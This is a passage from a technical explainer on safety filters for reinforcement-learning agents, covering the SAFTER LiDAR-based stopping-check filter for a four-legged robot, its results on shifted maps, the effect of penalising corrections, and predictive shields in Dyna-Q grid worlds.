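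Ranges computed from data account for errors in the estimates but not for later changes in the environment. If the floor becomes more slippery after the data is recorded, the true probabilities may fall outside the ranges. Collecting more data before the change makes this more likely because it narrows the ranges. Designers who expect such a change can widen the ranges by hand, but this causes more false alarms.

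The same idea can cover changes in another agent's behaviour. In one of the grids used by Pranger and Könighofer, an opponent chases the agent. They compute the shield once, before training, and assume that the opponent makes the most dangerous moves available. The shield remains valid against any opponent with the same moves, but it blocks actions that would be safe against a clumsy one.

### Local sensing and a stopping check

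Local sensing protects a filter against changes of layout because the same rule applies on any map, as with the nearest-wall filter described earlier. But the filter will miss any obstacle its sensors don't detect, such as one hidden behind another.

A stopping check tests whether the robot could still brake safely after the proposed action. The result doesn't depend on what the task policy would do next, so the check remains valid when the reward or the agent changes. It raises false alarms when braking would fail but swerving would work, and it misses dangers when the robot brakes less well than the designers assumed.

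*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) combines local sensing with a stopping check in a filter for a four-legged robot. The filter is analytic, meaning that engineers wrote its formulas and it learned nothing from data. The training maps therefore can't bias it, so the experiments test how far local sensing and a stopping check avoid the problems of learned filters.

A laser scanner (LiDAR) with a range of 5 metres measures the distance to the nearest surface in 120 directions, ten times a second. The filter treats each reading as a fixed point. It uses all the points, so it can account for a wall ahead, which the nearest-wall filter can miss.

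The filter then predicts what would happen if the robot braked. It assumes the speed falls from v to v × e^(−8t) after t seconds, which gives a stopping distance of v/8, or 25 centimetres at the top speed of 2 metres per second. It checks the robot's predicted position at 20 moments over the next four seconds against all 120 points (2,400 checks). No point may lie inside an ellipse around the robot at any of these moments. By the last one, the robot must also have almost stopped, and no point may lie inside a larger ellipse.

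Next, the filter combines these results with checks on the current motion into one safety margin. This margin is a smoothed version of the smallest individual margin and never exceeds it, so the smoothing can cause false alarms but not missed dangers. The filter lets the margin shrink by at most 0.8 times its current value per second, so the margin must shrink more slowly as the robot approaches an obstacle.

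For each proposed command u, this limit reduces to one inequality, a · u + b ≥ 0, where the filter computes a and b from the scan and the robot's current motion. If the command violates the inequality, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies it:

corrected u = u − a × (a · u + b) / |a|²

Suppose a command consists of forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, with a = (−2, 1, 0) and b = 1. The task policy proposes (1, 0, 0), which gives −2 + 1 = −1. Since |a|² is 5, the filter adds a fifth of a to the command and gets (0.6, 0.2, 0). The robot slows down and steps to the side. The real filter applies the correction to an internal command that the robot's speed follows with a short delay. The filter takes about 2.5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 31 for a numerical solver that handles all the checks separately.

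The larger ellipse used in the last check extends 1.19 metres in front of the robot's centre and 0.99 metres to each side, so a robot standing still in the middle of a passage 1.9 metres wide fails the check, even though it is only 31 centimetres wide. The extra margin lets the robot slide up to 60 centimetres further than predicted before an obstacle enters the ordinary safety zone, which gives some protection against a slippery floor.

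### How the robot did on new maps

Cinun and Hu trained the task policy with the filter on, using five maps with round obstacles and 200 start-goal pairs on each. They tested it on three new maps. The low-shift map keeps the obstacles in rows but has more of them and swaps the start and goal areas. The medium-shift map has narrower passages between the rows. The high-shift map has obstacles of different sizes, including a square one, and even tighter gaps.

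| Success rate | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Filter that checks only the current motion | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| SAFTER, with the stopping check | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| SAFTER variant with a numerical solver | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% |

All four policies had the same laser readings and training maps, so local sensing alone was not enough. The stopping check made a large difference on every map. It also seems to have slowed successful runs, which took 13 to 14 per cent longer than with the filter that checks only the current motion.

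The variant in the last row uses the same safety margin and solves the same correction problem by numerical optimisation. It did better on the high-shift map and worse on the medium-shift one. Since the two filters should make nearly the same corrections, the gaps probably come from differences in how the policies trained. The published spread is about what chance alone would produce in 25 batches of 20 episodes, so it gives little idea of how much a second training run would differ.

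On a real robot, the system succeeded in 22 of 30 runs on one layout, compared with 19 for the best competing method. On another layout it succeeded in 23 of 30, compared with 5 for the best competing method there. The three-run lead on the first layout could easily be chance, unlike the 18-run lead on the second.

Failures (collisions, falls or contact with the outer wall) rose from 1.2 per cent on the low-shift map to 38.6 per cent on the high-shift one, even though the filter never learned from the training maps. The task policy did learn from those maps, and it had a large influence on safety. On maps like those in training, it succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time without the filter and 99.7 per cent with it.

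Another experiment shows this influence more clearly. Training normally accounts for exactly how the filter will alter each of the policy's proposals. Cinun and Hu trained a second policy as if any change to a proposal would pass through the correction unaltered. With this policy, failures on the high-shift map rose from 38.6 to 93.8 per cent, although the filter worked as before. The filter can't prevent most failures on its own if the policy handles the map badly.

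The safety proof doesn't rule out such failures. It applies to a simplified robot whose filter acts continuously, while the real filter acts ten times a second and checks the braking path only at intervals. It doesn't cover hidden or moving obstacles, sensor noise, or errors in how the legs carry out commands. It also requires the safety margin to be positive at the start, and a narrow passage can make it negative. Tighter gaps may therefore explain part of the rise in failures, but the experiments don't isolate this cause.

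### Penalising corrections

The training reward included a small penalty whenever the filter corrected a proposal. Cinun and Hu also trained a policy without it.

| Map | Penalty for corrections | Success | Timeout | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shift | Yes | 98.8% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Low shift | No | 95.6% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Medium shift | Yes | 88.6% | 0% | 11.4% |
| Medium shift | No | 94.4% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
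| High shift | Yes | 61.4% | 0% | 38.6% |
| High shift | No | 76.2% | 3.2% | 20.6% |

Without the penalty, the robot had fewer failures and more timeouts on every map. A lower blocking threshold could have the same effect. On the low-shift map, removing the penalty is worthwhile only if a failure is more than about four times as bad as a timeout. On the other two maps, the success rate also rose.

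These figures do not measure the trade-off between false positives and false negatives, because the filter was the same in both cases and would respond identically to the same command in the same situation. Only the policy differed, so the robot reached different situations and proposed different commands. Some of the timeouts may follow justified corrections, and some of the avoided failures may result from better commands.

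One possible explanation is that the penalty teaches the policy to avoid corrections by behaving in ways that work on the training maps. A policy trained without the penalty can rely on the filter, which doesn't depend on those maps, but it may also keep pushing against an obstacle until time runs out. To measure the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers, researchers would have to keep one policy fixed, vary the filter's safety margin, and check which corrections were necessary.

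### When stopping leaves the agent stuck

A shield that stops the agent whenever a move is unsafe can prevent it from finishing its task, even if every block is correct. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this in two small grids. The Dyna-Q algorithm learns from real steps and from steps simulated with a model. After training, the researchers placed new obstacles across the agent's usual path. The agent ran into them without a shield. When a shield replaced each unsafe move with a stop, the agent stayed in front of the obstacles permanently.

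The predictive shield checks whether the agent's next few planned moves are safe. If they aren't, it copies the agent's estimates of future reward for the nearby cells and updates the copy by simulating moves with the shield on. The agent then uses the updated copy to choose its next move. When the shield checked only the immediate step, the agent moved in a loop. When the shield checked one step further, the agent found a way round the obstacles, with paths on average 6 per cent longer than the shortest.

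In the second grid, a gate was open in training but closed for the first steps of the test. The simple stopping shield did best because the agent waited at the gate and went through as soon as it opened. With the predictive shield, the agent needed 6 per cent more steps than the shortest route. If the gate had stayed closed for longer, the agent with the stopping shield would have kept waiting even though a detour would have been quicker.

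The paper describes the approach as robust to distribution shift without further training, but this depends on the designers supplying both a safety model that lists every possible result of every action in the new environment and a controller known to be safe there. The shield therefore already has the positions of the new obstacles when the test begins. In the lava grid, someone would have to update the safety model with the lava's new position. The experiments show that an agent can quickly find a new route after a correct block, but they don't test whether the shield can detect a danger missing from its model.

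The model is also harder to supply when obstacles move. To guarantee safety, the shield has to treat every cell that an obstacle might reach as occupied. An obstacle that can move one cell per step in any of the four directions could be in any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. In a seven-by-seven grid, a shield that looks three steps ahead would have to rule out more than half the cells because of a single obstacle.
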